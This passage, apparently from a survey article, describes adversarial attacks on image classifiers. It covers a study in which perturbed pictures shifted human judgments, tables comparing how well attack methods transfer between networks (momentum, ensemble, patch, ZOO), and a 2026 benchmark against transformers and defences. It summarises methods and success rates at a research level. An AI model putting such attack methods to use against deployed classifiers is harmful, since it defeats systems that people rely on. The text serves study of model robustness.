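The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of patterned masks, and then chose between two labels. The label pairs were cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. A flipped perturbation degrades the picture about as much as the original one but no longer lines up with the object. It changed the two test networks' answers at most 1.5% of the time.

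| Pair | People less accurate than on clean pictures | People less accurate than with a flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spider or snake | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

The second column is the stricter test. The effect there is modest, because about half the participants would be less accurate by chance alone. Averaged over all trials, the difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline significant for spiders and snakes.

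Another test checked whether the attack pushed people towards a particular label or only damaged the picture. Participants had to choose between two labels for a picture that fitted neither, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". In all three groups, they chose the label the attack targeted significantly more than half the time. This test used slightly larger changes, at 40 levels.

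People given unlimited time to look generally still recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suspect that the ensemble and the blurring layer were important, but they explored this only informally, on one picture of a cat that already looked rather like a dog.

### Early and transferable attacks compared

The table includes some early attacks from previous sections. It isn't a ranking, because the networks, datasets and counting methods differ. However, the gradient-sign, repeated-step and single-source momentum figures can be compared directly, because they come from the same test by Dong and colleagues.

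| Attack | Information needed | What the attacker optimises | Pixels changed | Visibility | Success on source | Success on unseen victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change (2013), MNIST | Source's weights | Size of the change | Potentially all | Faint | 100% | 5–26% |
| One gradient-sign step | Source's weights | Loss, in one step | Nearly all | Faint | 72% | 25–28% |
| Repeated steps | Source's weights | Loss, in many steps | Nearly all | Faint | 100% | 16–23% |
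| One pixel, CIFAR-10 | Victim's scores | Score of one label | 1 | Often a visible dot | 23–35% | Not tested |
| ZOO | Victim's scores, about 384,000 queries | Size and loss together | Potentially all | Very faint | 89% | Not needed |
| Substitute, traffic signs | Victim's labels and a few hundred pictures | Substitute's loss | Nearly all | Visible | Over 98% | 64–69% |
| Four-model ensemble, chosen label | Weights of four other models | Average score of the chosen label | Nearly all | Visible | 63–99% | 11–46% |
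| Momentum, one source | Source's weights | Loss, with steadier steps | Nearly all | Faint | 100% | 36–49% |
| Momentum, three sources | Weights of three other models | Loss on averaged logits | Nearly all | Faint | Over 99% | 70–88% |
| Universal perturbation | Source's weights and 10,000 photographs | Share of photographs whose label changes | Nearly all | Faint | 78–94% | 39–74% |
| Adversarial patch | Weights of four other models and many photographs | Chosen label's score over random scenes | Those under the patch | Conspicuous | Depends on patch size | Depends on patch size |
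| Ten-model ensemble (2018) | Weights of ten other models | Score of the chosen class | Nearly all | Noticeable | 100%, by selection | 57–89% |

The patch and the targeted ensemble attack achieved their higher success rates with conspicuous changes, while the momentum attack with three source models kept to the same 16-level limit as the attacks on one network. So better transfer didn't always require allowing larger changes, though it usually required more source models, photographs or queries.

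### Transfer since 2017

The momentum attack is still a standard starting point. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) lists it among the typical optimisation-based attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a February 2026 benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, uses it as the default base for testing many newer methods. Some of the attacks covered transform the picture before each gradient calculation, some change the loss or the way gradients pass through the source network, and others train a separate network to produce the perturbations.

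In its main tests, the benchmark computes attack images on ResNet-50, with pixel changes of up to 16 levels, and tests them on other networks. The table averages the results over three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. VMI, EMI and GRA are later gradient-based attacks. VMI uses gradients from random points around the image, while EMI uses gradients from points along the previous step's direction.

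| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 45% | 16% | 29% |
| Repeated steps | 99.6% | 29% | 12% | 25% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 50% | 23% | 32% |
| VMI | 99.6% | 65% | 47% | 41% |
| EMI | 100% | 77% | 44% | 41% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 83% | 63% | 57% |

The three oldest attacks rank in the same order as in 2017, but the newer ones transfer much better, even from a convolutional network to transformers. GRA fooled ViT, the hardest of the four transformers to fool, 46.3% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the momentum attack. An attacker with one ordinary source network can now fool other convolutional networks about as often as Dong and colleagues did with three, though the target networks differ.

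The figures for the defences need more caution because they count every wrong label. The adversarially trained network had error rates of 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against the three oldest attacks. Such similar rates suggest that many of these errors were mistakes the network would have made without an attack.

Three of the later methods in the same comparison, I-FGS²M, VA-I-FGSM and AI-FGTM, had lower average success rates than the 2017 momentum attack. The benchmark paper concludes that some earlier studies probably didn't compare their methods fairly with existing ones.
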